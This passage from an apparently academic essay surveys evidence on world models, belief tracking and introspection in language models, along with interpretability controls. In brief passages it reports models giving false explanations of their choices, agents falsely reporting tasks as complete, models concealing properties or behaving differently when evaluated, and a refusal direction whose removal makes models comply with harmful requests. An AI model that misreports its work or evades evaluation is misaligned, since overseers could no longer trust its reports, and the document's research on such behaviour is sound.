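The Manhattan networks chose a valid turn almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes generated by the network trained on random routes, the map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets.

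Some of the low scores may be slightly unfair, because a network trained on championship games learns that good players avoid certain legal moves, and the tests treat any move with a probability below 1% as rejected. But this can't explain the results with detours, where the network only had to keep making legal moves.

These findings are compatible with the editing experiments. Nanda and colleagues edited the network trained on random games, which passes the coherence tests. The network trained on championship games fails them, even though a non-linear probe can read its board with an error rate of 9.4%. The difference seems to come from the training data, since random games reach a much wider and less predictable range of positions than expert games. The narrow rules are also compatible with the editing experiments, because enough of them together can track the board almost always correctly.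 But they do suggest that a network might fail in unusual positions.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for such positions in chess. They trained 24 networks and tested each against a program that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. None of the networks always played legally. One trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this program, and in 67% of games against an opponent that moved at random.

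Random training data was not clearly better here. A network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in only 11% of games against the random opponent, though it had seen more games, and a network that plays well may also win before it has many chances to make an illegal move. Training data coverage is therefore a plausible explanation of the Othello result, but not a general law.

Balogh and Jelasity also report that the board states they extracted had no causal role in most of their networks' predictions. However, their probes read the last layer, which may be too late for the board state to affect the prediction. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers trained on several versions of Othello, shows how much the layer can matter. Applying one fixed rotation to the activations at any of the first seven layers switched a network from classic Othello to a variant called Iago,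 which it then played nearly as well as usual. At the eighth and final layer, the rotation worked for the first prediction but became less effective as the game went on, because the earlier layers had already processed the moves as classic Othello. The chess result is a good reason not to assume that a network uses every board state a probe can extract, but it leaves open what the earlier layers do.

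### Boards and maps in larger models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models learned very similar board features, which the researchers could match to the real board with up to 99% accuracy. This shows that the finding does not depend on one small architecture, but it does not show whether the models use the features they encode.

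Behavioural tests of general-purpose models are less encouraging, though many of the models are now old. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) compared the legal moves in the chess positions that models predicted with the legal moves in the actual positions. The models lost track of the game over long sequences. GPT-4 solved every one of the simple seating puzzles that Vafa and colleagues gave it, but when they described the same set of possible seatings in two different ways, it judged further statements consistently in only 21% of cases.

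In the most informative study of larger models, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) arranged names of fruit on a grid and gave Qwen3 models a random walk across it, as a list of neighbouring fruits. The models then had to say which fruit was two steps to the right of another, after a few examples of such moves. They did badly, but they did much better when the prompt also contained up to 32 worked demonstrations on grids with the fruits arranged differently.

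A linear probe identified neighbouring fruits equally well with and without the demonstrations, so the models had the map in both cases. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the part of the activations that carried the map and, for comparison, a random part of the same size. The extra damage from erasing the map was greater when the prompt contained demonstrations, so the demonstrations had apparently led the models to use a map they already had. The researchers describe this use as partial and accept that some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as eliminating candidates.

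A strong claim about board tracking is therefore justified for one small network. The Othello network trained on random games encodes who owns each square, relative to the player whose turn it is, and uses that encoding to choose legal moves, though probably not exclusively. For larger models, there is good evidence that boards and small maps can be read from their internal states, and some evidence that the models use them. Broader claims need evidence from outside games. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that the Othello network's board representation plays a causal role, but adds that a model that tracks a board can't necessarily track the wider world, which is open-ended, noisy and unpredictable.

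### Belief tracking and the false-belief test

In the false-belief test described earlier, somebody moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away. Asking where Maxi will look is a better test than asking where the chocolate is, because the right answer is a place where the chocolate isn't. But a model could also pass by naming the place where the chocolate started. Altered versions of the story help to separate these explanations:

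| Version of the story | Answer from tracking Maxi's belief | Answer from naming the real place | Answer from naming the first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxi is away during the move | Blue | Green | Blue |
| Maxi watches the move | Green | Green | Blue |
| The cupboards have transparent doors | Green | Green | Blue |

No single version rules out both shortcuts, so a model has to pass the original and at least one altered version, and ideally many variants of each.

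Recent models match people on many of the standard tests, according to van Duijn and colleagues, but small changes to the tests can still cause errors. They cite findings by Ullman (2023) and by Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) that a story resembling a false-belief test can lead models to attribute a false belief to a character whose belief is true, which is the mistake in the last column. They also cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who argue that similar scores from children and models do not show similar underlying computations. Models need several orders of magnitude more text than children do before they begin to pass.

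Evidence from inside models is much more limited. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained linear probes on the outputs of attention heads. The probes could separately decode what the main character believed and what was true in the story. Shifting activations along the directions identified with the probes changed the models' performance on belief questions, even for kinds of task the probes had not been trained on.

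A probe for Maxi's belief might instead be detecting where the chocolate started, and the test itself has the same problem. In the original story, Maxi thinks the chocolate is where it started, so a researcher can separate the two only by including stories in which Maxi sees the move. The steering result is also less specific than the Othello edits. Changing one square in Othello produced the particular moves that the new board allowed. Steering that raises or lowers scores on belief questions might alter the encoded belief, or it might make the model generally more or less sensitive to what characters have seen. The effect also carried over to other tasks, which is compatible with both explanations.

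Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) studied more model families and found that belief representations became more accurate with model size and with training to follow instructions. The representation of what was true in the story was fairly stable, but the representation of a character's belief changed with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording should have made no difference, so the fragility seen in test answers also appears in the activations.

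### Agents that must act on others' beliefs

Answering a question about Maxi's beliefs is different from taking them into account while doing something else. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks in which several agents share a simulated house. Each agent has private information, may be unable to enter some rooms, and can send only a limited number of messages. For example, one agent might put a bowl on a table, and another might have to confirm that it is there. The second agent can do this only if it has seen the bowl or received a message about it, so the first agent has to realise that its partner doesn't know.

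To check that agents weren't failing only because they couldn't navigate or pick things up, the researchers also ran each task with all private information revealed to everyone, and discarded any task the agents still failed. At the end of each run, they asked the agents direct questions about what the others knew. On the hard half of the benchmark, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, but they answered an average of 45.0% of these questions correctly.

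That comparison exaggerates the gap. The first figure requires three successes in a row and the second is an average over single attempts. If a model completed 5% of tasks on each attempt, independently, it would complete one three times in a row only about once in 8,000 tasks. Average success on single attempts gives a fairer comparison for four of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions, standard | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions, hard |
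|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

A large gap remains on the hard tasks, but on the standard tasks the two Gemini models acted successfully more often than they answered the belief questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. The two sets differ partly because of how Juneja and colleagues made them. A language model wrote new tasks using earlier ones as examples, and current models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard set and 80% of those used for the standard set. This should lower the completion rate whatever the reason for the failures. It doesn't explain why all four models answered belief questions better on the hard set, so the questions there may have been easier.

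Juneja and colleagues attribute 93% of the failures they examined to poor coordination, such as agents withholding information that a partner needed. An agent might do this because it has no record of what its partner knows, or because it has one and doesn't use it. Its actions look the same either way. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use what they encode about beliefs only when a situation looks like a test of beliefs. The fruit-grid study makes this more plausible, since its models encoded a map but made little use of it until they saw demonstrations.

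The obvious experiment is to change an encoded belief while agents cooperate on a task that never mentions beliefs, and see whether their actions change to match. Van Duijn and colleagues propose doing this in the card game Hanabi and know of nobody who has tried it.

So far, the internal evidence covers only a few fairly small models. When these models read a false-belief story, their activations carry information about a character's belief as well as about the facts, and intervening along the directions that carry this information affects their answers to questions about beliefs. Larger models pass many more tests, but that evidence is almost entirely behavioural, and it does not show that they will take a partner's beliefs into account when nobody asks about those beliefs.

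### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Researchers can't take a model's account of how it reached an answer at face value. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described using column addition, but researchers found a different method inside it. Models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe their thoughts and feelings, so they can produce a convincing description whether or not it corresponds to anything inside them. The same model can also play a character that claims to be conscious and another that denies it.

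In controlled experiments, models have given wrong explanations for their own choices. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which the correct answer came first in every multiple-choice example in the prompt. Models picked up the pattern and tended to choose the first option, but generally gave other reasons for their choices. In a study by Chen and colleagues (2025), models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt, but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. In classic psychology experiments, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real causes.

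Introspection requires a model to have access to information about itself that an observer of its behaviour lacks, so an accurate self-report isn't necessarily introspection. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models can often estimate how likely they are to answer a question correctly. But an outside observer who knows which kinds of question models tend to get wrong could make similar estimates.

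Binder and colleagues (2025) tested for privileged access by training one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and training a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it had information about itself that was not in the examples. Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage for grammar. When they asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own sentence probabilities no better than those of other models. Models may therefore have privileged access to some facts about themselves and not others. Another possible explanation for the first result is that the second model was worse at learning the task.

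### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2025) tested introspection by changing the internal state that the model was supposed to report. The researcher used concept injection, a form of steering that adds a pattern associated with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, while the model processes an unrelated prompt. The researcher then asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the model gave a sensible answer in at least some trials. For example, it mentioned an "overly intense, high-volume concept" when the pattern for capital letters was added.

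The advantage of this design is that the researcher knows what the right answer is. With an ordinary self-report, there is usually nothing to check it against. But a few correct answers are not enough, because a model might claim to notice something whenever it is asked. The test therefore needs trials with no injection. How much a positive report should change a researcher's mind depends on the ratio of two rates:

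$$\frac{P(\text{injection} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{no injection} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{injection})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{no injection})} \times \frac{P(\text{injection})}{P(\text{no injection})}$$

If a model reports something unusual in 30% of trials with an injection and 25% of trials without one, the ratio of these rates is 1.2, and its reports are nearly worthless as evidence of an injection. If it makes a false report in only 1% of trials without an injection, the ratio is 30, and a positive report is good evidence of one. The model still misses 70% of injections, so a report of nothing unusual is very weak evidence that there was no injection.

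Even if a model makes few false reports, its correct reports may not come from introspection. Adding a pattern for loudness makes a model more likely to write about loudness, whatever the question is. The pattern might therefore lead the model to say "I notice something loud" in the same way it might lead it to start a story about a brass band. One control is to inject the same pattern and ask an unrelated yes-or-no question, to see whether the injection makes the model say yes more often in general. It also helps to check whether the model reports that something is unusual before it has written anything about the concept. If it does, it can't be inferring the injection from its own text.

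More recent work looks for the internal process that could produce such reports. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) identified a small part of a model's activations, the "J-space", that holds a few dozen concepts at a time. They found it by looking for directions that make the model more disposed to produce a particular word. The contents of the J-space strongly influence what the model reports. They also include intermediate steps that the model never writes down, and replacing one concept with another redirects many later computations. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these activations, the model could still write fluently and classify text, but it was much worse at flexible reasoning. Having the model write out its reasoning prevented most of this decline.

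The J-space influences reports partly because the researchers selected its directions for their effect on words. The unwritten steps are more surprising, and they provide information for introspection that the model uses in its reasoning and can also put into words. But being able to express a concept differs from recognising that the concept is active. A model with "spider" in its J-space may be more likely to say "spider" without being able to report that it was thinking about spiders a moment ago.

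Agents also make reports about themselves that are easier to check. Shapira and colleagues (2026) found agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they weren't. Researchers can check a report like this by looking at the files, without settling whether the agent can introspect.

The experiments suggest that some models can, under some conditions, report a change that a researcher has made to their internal state, and can predict some of their own behaviour better than an observer trained on examples of it. Both abilities are narrow and unreliable, and neither gives much reason to trust a model's ordinary explanations of its answers.

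## Is evidence about mechanisms stronger than evidence about behaviour?

The claim that the Othello network tracks a board rests on experiments on the network's internals, while most claims about belief tracking in large models rest on the models' answers to test questions. The best-known philosophical argument that internal evidence is simply the better kind concerns an imaginary machine.

### A machine that answers from a table

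Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could converse like an intelligent person without being intelligent. In his example, programmers list every sensible typed conversation up to some fixed length and store the list in a machine. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The person then types C, and the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with A, B and C. Block's view is that this machine isn't intelligent because the programmers did all the thinking when they decided which conversations were sensible.

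Block used the machine to defend psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to anything anyone might type, yet only one of them might be intelligent. If so, no behavioural test can settle whether a system is intelligent.

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a person has 10,000 sensible things to type at each turn, then after 20 turns the machine must be ready for

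$$10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80}$$

different sequences, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, make this reply and add that the machine would take forever to find its answers, so a scientist could reject it on behavioural grounds alone. (Forever is an exaggeration, since the list is finite, but signals would need an enormous time to cross a store of that size.) They conclude that a scientist who gets prompt, sensible answers to almost any question can reasonably infer intelligence, subject to what is already known about the system.

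This rules out the possibility that an actual chatbot is a complete table of conversations. It doesn't affect Block's thesis, which is about what intelligence is, because a merely possible machine is enough for that argument. Actual systems could also still rely on smaller tables. A table of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 would fit on a phone, and a model can memorise the answers to a benchmark.

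The size argument does work for larger tasks. There are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each has $2 \times 10^{12}$ bytes of storage. If it reliably adds random ten-digit numbers, it isn't looking up the answers. But this inference uses a fact about the model's insides, its storage capacity, and it rules out only lookup. Column addition and many other methods would easily fit in that storage.

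*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour disqualifies it from being intelligent, and that its internal processes are irrelevant. The argument has some merit, because a table finished last year contains no sensible answer about this morning's news. But a language model without a search tool has the same gap, and few people would take that as proof that it lacks intelligence.

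### Grzankowski's case for looking inside

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, applied Block's reasoning to language models. The target was a 2023 study in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

Grzankowski's first objection is that the authority of these tests comes from what psychologists already know about people. When a child passes a false-belief test, they already know that the child's brain resembles the brains of adults who pass the test by thinking. They have similar but more limited knowledge about crows. They have no such knowledge about a language model, which has also learned from far more text than any child has read, so the same score is weaker evidence when a model achieves it.

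The other objection is that a system can be flexible and still process words without regard to their meaning. Grzankowski draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an internal state represents something if it reliably indicates that thing and the system has come to use the state because of this. Grzankowski recommends looking for such states inside models. The circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. Grzankowski calls this a "dumb process", since a competent speaker might use the fact that people don't usually give things to themselves. Grzankowski finds the Othello network more promising because its internal board guides its moves.

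However, the verdict on the name circuit also depends on a view of what competent speakers do, which comes largely from studying how people use language. The circuit also causes mistakes in GPT-2's behaviour. An extra mention of Mary, for example, often led it to choose John. So it is unclear whether the process is dumb in itself or because of the mistakes it causes.

In another of Grzankowski's examples, two models reject every Hispanic applicant for a mortgage. One represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it. The other responds to a financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide perfectly with ethnicity. Grzankowski thinks that both should be shut down, but that only the first implements racism. As long as the coincidence lasts, the models make identical decisions, so we could tell them apart only by examining their internals.

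*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives behaviour a larger role, treating it as a reasonable default basis for attributing undemanding states such as beliefs. Later evidence can overturn these attributions, and the paper urges more caution about consciousness. It also rejects what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy: describing a model's computation as matrix multiplication doesn't show that the model isn't reasoning, just as describing a person's brain as firing neurons doesn't show that the person isn't. On this view, evidence about mechanisms undermines an attribution only if it reveals a specific competing explanation, such as a stored answer.

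### The case for starting with behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal methods are too fragile to establish that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that a belief-like state should be mostly accurate, cohere with other such states, occur across topics and guide the model's output. Researchers usually look for such a state by training a probe to separate true statements from false ones. An early probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, but later probes did better.

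Friedman and Duede doubt that even a good probe could distinguish belief from acceptance. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent, and plan accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance can guide action, fit with other states and occur across subject areas, just as belief does. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what someone accepts depends on the practical stakes. To find out which state a model has, researchers need to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the model does.

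They find a parallel in neuroscience, which Krakauer and colleagues (2017) criticised for studying circuits without enough attention to behaviour. Some fish sense their surroundings through a weak electric field and adjust it when a neighbour's field interferes. Scientists had mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. Watching fish catch prey showed them that broad signals like these mainly serve communication, while prey produces narrow, local ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

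The fish example is a good argument for letting behaviour guide internal research, but not for skipping that research, since the scientists still had to find the filter. Behaviour could guide research on acceptance in the same way. A researcher could vary the stakes and check whether the probe's reading changes with them. Friedman and Duede say that designing the data for this would be a research task in itself, which is a practical difficulty rather than an objection in principle.

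Friedman and Duede want behavioural tests to be severe, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. This is a good standard, but behavioural tests can't always meet it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model without it. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may act differently when they detect observation, and that good behaviour in one context may not carry over to another.

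Palminteri and Wu defend behavioural evidence in the case of consciousness, but their argument applies more widely. Some researchers would credit a machine with consciousness only if it performed the computations that theories associate with consciousness in people. Palminteri and Wu point out that scientists arrived at those theories by explaining human behaviour, and that they identify neural markers by their correlation with behaviour. They therefore propose to infer a capacity $C$ from behaviour $B$ using Bayes' rule:

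$$P(C \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(B)}$$

Behaviour is strong evidence of a capacity when it is likely given the capacity and unlikely otherwise. Fluent conversation used to be unlikely without a conscious speaker, but developers now train models on text written by conscious people, so the probability of the behaviour, $P(B)$, is much higher. Palminteri and Wu call this the mimicry problem, and respond that researchers should allow for it in the calculation and design tests that a mimic is unlikely to pass. They also concede that finding the right computations inside a system could be sufficient evidence, and deny only that it is necessary.

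### How each kind of evidence depends on the other

To use this formula, a researcher has to estimate how likely the behaviour would be without the capacity, which requires knowing something about how the system works or what it learned from. Behaviour is usually consistent with several internal explanations. If a system could only solve problems like 36 + 59 by adding or guessing, a long run of correct answers would be excellent evidence that it adds. The same run is weaker evidence if the system might have stored the answers, and a researcher can't tell from the answers how likely that is.

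An internal state gets its name from the behaviour that goes with it. Hilary Putnam imagined Super-Super-Spartans, who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Palminteri and Wu grant that a visiting scientist with brain-recording equipment would eventually detect the pain. But the scientist would recognise the brain activity as pain only because the same activity accompanies groans in other people. Similarly, researchers call a direction in a model's activations "deception" because it separates examples they have labelled deceptive from examples they have labelled honest, so the name is wrong if the labels are wrong.

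Evidence about mechanisms can still sometimes override behaviour when the two conflict. The first people to make thermometers had to check them against what felt hot or cold, yet people now trust a thermometer over their own hands. Researchers could come to trust an internal marker in the same way if it agreed with behaviour in clear cases and then made successful predictions in unclear ones. The marker is hardest to trust when a model hides a property, because researchers will have calibrated it on models that show the property and must assume that the same internal state is present in both.

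### Must a capacity work as it does in people?

Evidence about mechanisms can mislead if we assume that a model must do a task the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf call this assumption mechanistic chauvinism and sum it up in the slogan that all cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds by combining an estimate of the sum's size with its last digit, and somebody might conclude that it can't really add because it doesn't carry digits as people do. Millière and Rathkopf instead judge a method by whether it is general and flexible. A giant table of memorised sums isn't competence at addition because it can't handle new cases, but an unfamiliar algorithm that does handle them may well be.

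Their reason for rejecting the table differs from Block's. Block's machine has an answer ready for every conversation up to its limit, so within that limit there are no new cases for it to fail on. Anyone who still thinks it is unintelligent needs another reason, perhaps that it never works anything out. Someone who cares only about generality might accept that the machine is competent and object only to the size of its memory.

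Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that humans are the right standard because human thought is the only undisputed example and models learn from human data. They agree that research has to begin with the human case. But if a capacity is defined partly by its physical implementation in humans, computers will lack it by definition and no experiment will be relevant. They recommend using the human case as a template when looking for a capacity, and revising the description of that capacity as researchers learn more about the mechanisms. They also warn against the opposite mistake of seeing a human concept in a feature that contributes little to what the network does.

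Differences from humans can still matter. If Haiku's method fails on long numbers, that limits what it can add, whether or not people use the same method. A psychologist who wants to use a language model to explain how children add needs the model to use a similar method to theirs, because the claim is about children.

### Do critics change their criteria when models succeed?

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro says many critics accept that a model performed well but deny that its performance is evidence of anything. Sceptics responded in the same way to New Caledonian crows. As the crows made hooked tools, bent wire and used one tool to fetch another, sceptics attributed their success first to instinct, then to conditioned reflexes, then to specialised adaptations. Gilestro challenges sceptics about AI to say what would change their minds. They must commit to a measurable criterion before seeing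 the results, and it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

The sceptics' best answer is that new information can justify changing a criterion. A test is good evidence only while there is no easier way to pass it, and people may not discover an easier way until something has passed. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Investigators then had people who didn't know the answers ask the questions, and found that Hans had been responding to unintentional cues. They introduced this new criterion after Hans had met the old one, but it was fair because they had a specific rival explanation and a test that Hans could have passed.

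Sceptics about language models can do the same, and many do when they rewrite a benchmark to check for memorisation. But sceptics can't give this answer if they say that real understanding is missing and can't say what difference it would make. Gilestro accepts that a particular objection about mechanism or training data can be valid, and treats such objections as signs of prejudice only when critics apply them wholesale.

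Gilestro's demand for consistency also applies to some specific objections. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some earlier language models gave this answer even when the prompt said that the mother had died, which is good evidence that they were matching a familiar riddle. But as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude from this that people can't reason.

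### Evidence relative to a claim

Gupta and colleagues argue in *Position* that their levels of evidence are relative to the claim and do not form a ranking. For example, a study can identify a narrow cause of a behaviour without first showing that the behaviour has harmful effects. We can test this view with three claims about a hypothetical model that correctly answers all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

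The first claim is that the model can do this task. If that means reliably giving the right answers, behaviour is enough to establish it, because the evaluator has tried every case. A researcher who then found that the model used a stored table might deny that it was adding, but the answers would be just as reliable. Seth and Sankarapu also treat behavioural evidence as enough to show that a capability is present. Internal evidence would matter more if the model had failed, because it might have a general method that something else interferes with.

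The second claim is that the model does the task by carrying digits. Its perfect record is almost no help in testing this, because it contains no errors to analyse. Interventions can provide better evidence. Gupta and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a direction in the activations of several open models that seemed to control refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but still scored close to normal on general tests, so the change wasn't just the result of damage. Even this result identifies only part of a mechanism, and other accounts of the rest may fit equally well.

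The third claim is that the model will still add correctly when the numbers are longer. Repeating the original 10,000 sums would not test this. Finding out how the model adds might help, since a stored table would fail on longer numbers and column addition would not. But it would be quicker to give the model a few hundred three-digit sums. That would answer the question for three-digit numbers without any theory of the mechanism, even if the model used a different method for them than for shorter numbers.

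Internal evidence is therefore most valuable for predicting behaviour in conditions that nobody can test beforehand, such as when nothing suggests to a model that it is being evaluated. The prediction depends on the same mechanism operating in those conditions. That isn't guaranteed even in a small network. The one trained on Othello, for example, seems to rely partly on simpler rules late in the game.

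## What controls and reporting are proposed for claims about internal mechanisms?

To predict a model's behaviour from a mechanism, researchers need good evidence that the mechanism exists, and experiments provide this only under certain assumptions. Suppose a researcher patches an attention head and the model's answer changes. This supports the claim that the head is part of the normal mechanism only if the patch did not activate a pathway that is usually idle. Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, call such conditions identification assumptions. They argue that papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, should have to state the assumptions behind any causal claims they make.

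### What papers leave out

Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some of the assumptions and four stated none.

Five of the ten papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions the claim also depended on. A circuit might score 87% for faithfulness, but a different circuit might score just as well, so the score alone doesn't show which one the model uses. Three more papers discussed their scores with caveats but did not clearly separate the scores from the assumptions. The two that did were both about how methods fail, and one of them was the study of dormant pathways by Makelov and colleagues.

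In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and found that 19 had used a validation score in place of assumptions if disagreements were settled in a paper's favour, or 26 if they were settled against it. The more lenient count included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching, where researchers had already published a good deal about misleading results.

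These figures have serious limits. The samples are small and non-random, and only one person coded the first ten papers. In the larger audit, the coders read only titles and abstracts. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions, but an abstract can't show whether a paper has one. The evidence that these sections are missing therefore comes almost entirely from the first ten papers.

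The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When another person recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the earlier labels was only 0.08. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would have the same effect. The audits are good evidence that some prominent papers omit their assumptions, but they don't reliably measure how common this is.

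### Controls and what they rule out

A researcher can test many of these assumptions with a control, which is a comparison that should come out differently if a rival explanation is correct.

| Control | What the researcher does | Alternative it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random or untrained network | Repeats the analysis on a network with random weights | The method would find this in any network, or the information was already in the input |
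| Shuffled labels | Fits the probe to labels in a random order | The probe is flexible enough to fit anything |
| Random components or directions of matched size | Ablates equally many random heads, or steers along a random direction of the same length | Any disturbance of this size has the same effect |
| Same-computation prompts | Patches between prompts that require the same operation | The patch transfers general context, not the operation |
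| Same-answer prompts | Patches between prompts that require different operations but have the same answer | The patch transfers the answer, not the operation |
| General-capability check | Tests the altered model on unrelated tasks | The intervention simply damaged the model |
| Known-mechanism test model | Applies the method to a network whose mechanism researchers built in or already understand | The method misses real mechanisms or reports false ones |
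| Held-out inputs | Tests the explanation on new names, wordings or topics | The explanation fits only the examples used to find it |

Clock times can illustrate the controls that change the prompts. "3 hours after 2:00" and "3 hours before 8:00" both have the answer 5:00. If a head carries the operation, patching it from the first question into the second should change the answer to 11:00. If it carries the answer, the output should stay at 5:00. In Quirke's study, patching between two questions with the same operation had at least as large an effect as patching between questions with different operations, which shows why the same-computation control is useful.

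Barez and colleagues propose measuring an intervention's specificity by dividing its effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If ablating a head lowers performance by 4 points on the target and 1 point on each control, its specificity is 4/5 (0.8) with one control behaviour and 4/14 (about 0.29) with ten. Specificity scores are therefore hard to interpret or compare across studies without the list of control behaviours.

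Testing a method on models whose mechanisms are known is the only control in the table that can show whether the method finds what it should. A method can pass all the other controls and still miss most of the mechanism. But success on these models is limited evidence that the method works on ordinary language models, because their mechanisms may be much messier.

### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 points contain only noise, about 500 will pass a test with a 5% false positive rate.

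Méloux and colleagues created a similar example for *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights, then looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after correction.

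A probe on the same random network could also predict sentiment to some extent, and this is harder to dismiss as luck. Even random weights preserve the difference between words such as "awful" and "superb", so the right comparison is with random networks rather than with guessing. If $B$ is the number of randomised networks and $k$ is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

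$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If four of 100 randomised networks match the trained network, $p$ is 5/101, or about 0.05. Twenty randomised networks are enough to get $p$ below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 randomised networks for each. Sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they were not significantly different from probes on randomised networks at any layer. Part-of-speech probes beat those on randomised networks only at the middle layers.

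The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small model Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the model's learned token representations (embeddings) and randomised only the layers that process them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, which fell to about 38% after the randomised layers had processed them. The trained layers did somewhat better than the randomised ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. The trained layers therefore add something, but much of the information about location was already in the embeddings.

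BERT may still have information about sentiment. The test measures what the trained network adds to the information a random network preserves, so it is the right test for a claim that the model computes sentiment. Someone who only wants a working sentiment detector has less reason to care whether the information was already in the words.

Random networks also don't solve the deeper problem that several explanations may fit the trained network equally well. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with two units, A and B, that both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose a researcher tests each candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and comparing its outputs with the network's. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

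The researcher can distinguish between the circuits with another test, which sets A to 1 when the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. A similar test on B rules out the circuit that contains only A. Until the researcher runs these tests, they should report that all three circuits fit.

This is why Méloux and colleagues want to treat interpretability as statistical inference. An explanation $e$ becomes an estimate, which researchers judge by its average error over a stated set of questions:

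$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{explanation's answer to } q)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question about what the network would output, perhaps after an intervention, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The researcher also has to say which explanations were candidates. If the questions are swaps and $D$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, interchange intervention accuracy is $1 - L(e)$. Researchers would report the remaining error, the uncertainty, the comparison with random networks, and any other explanations that fit about as well.

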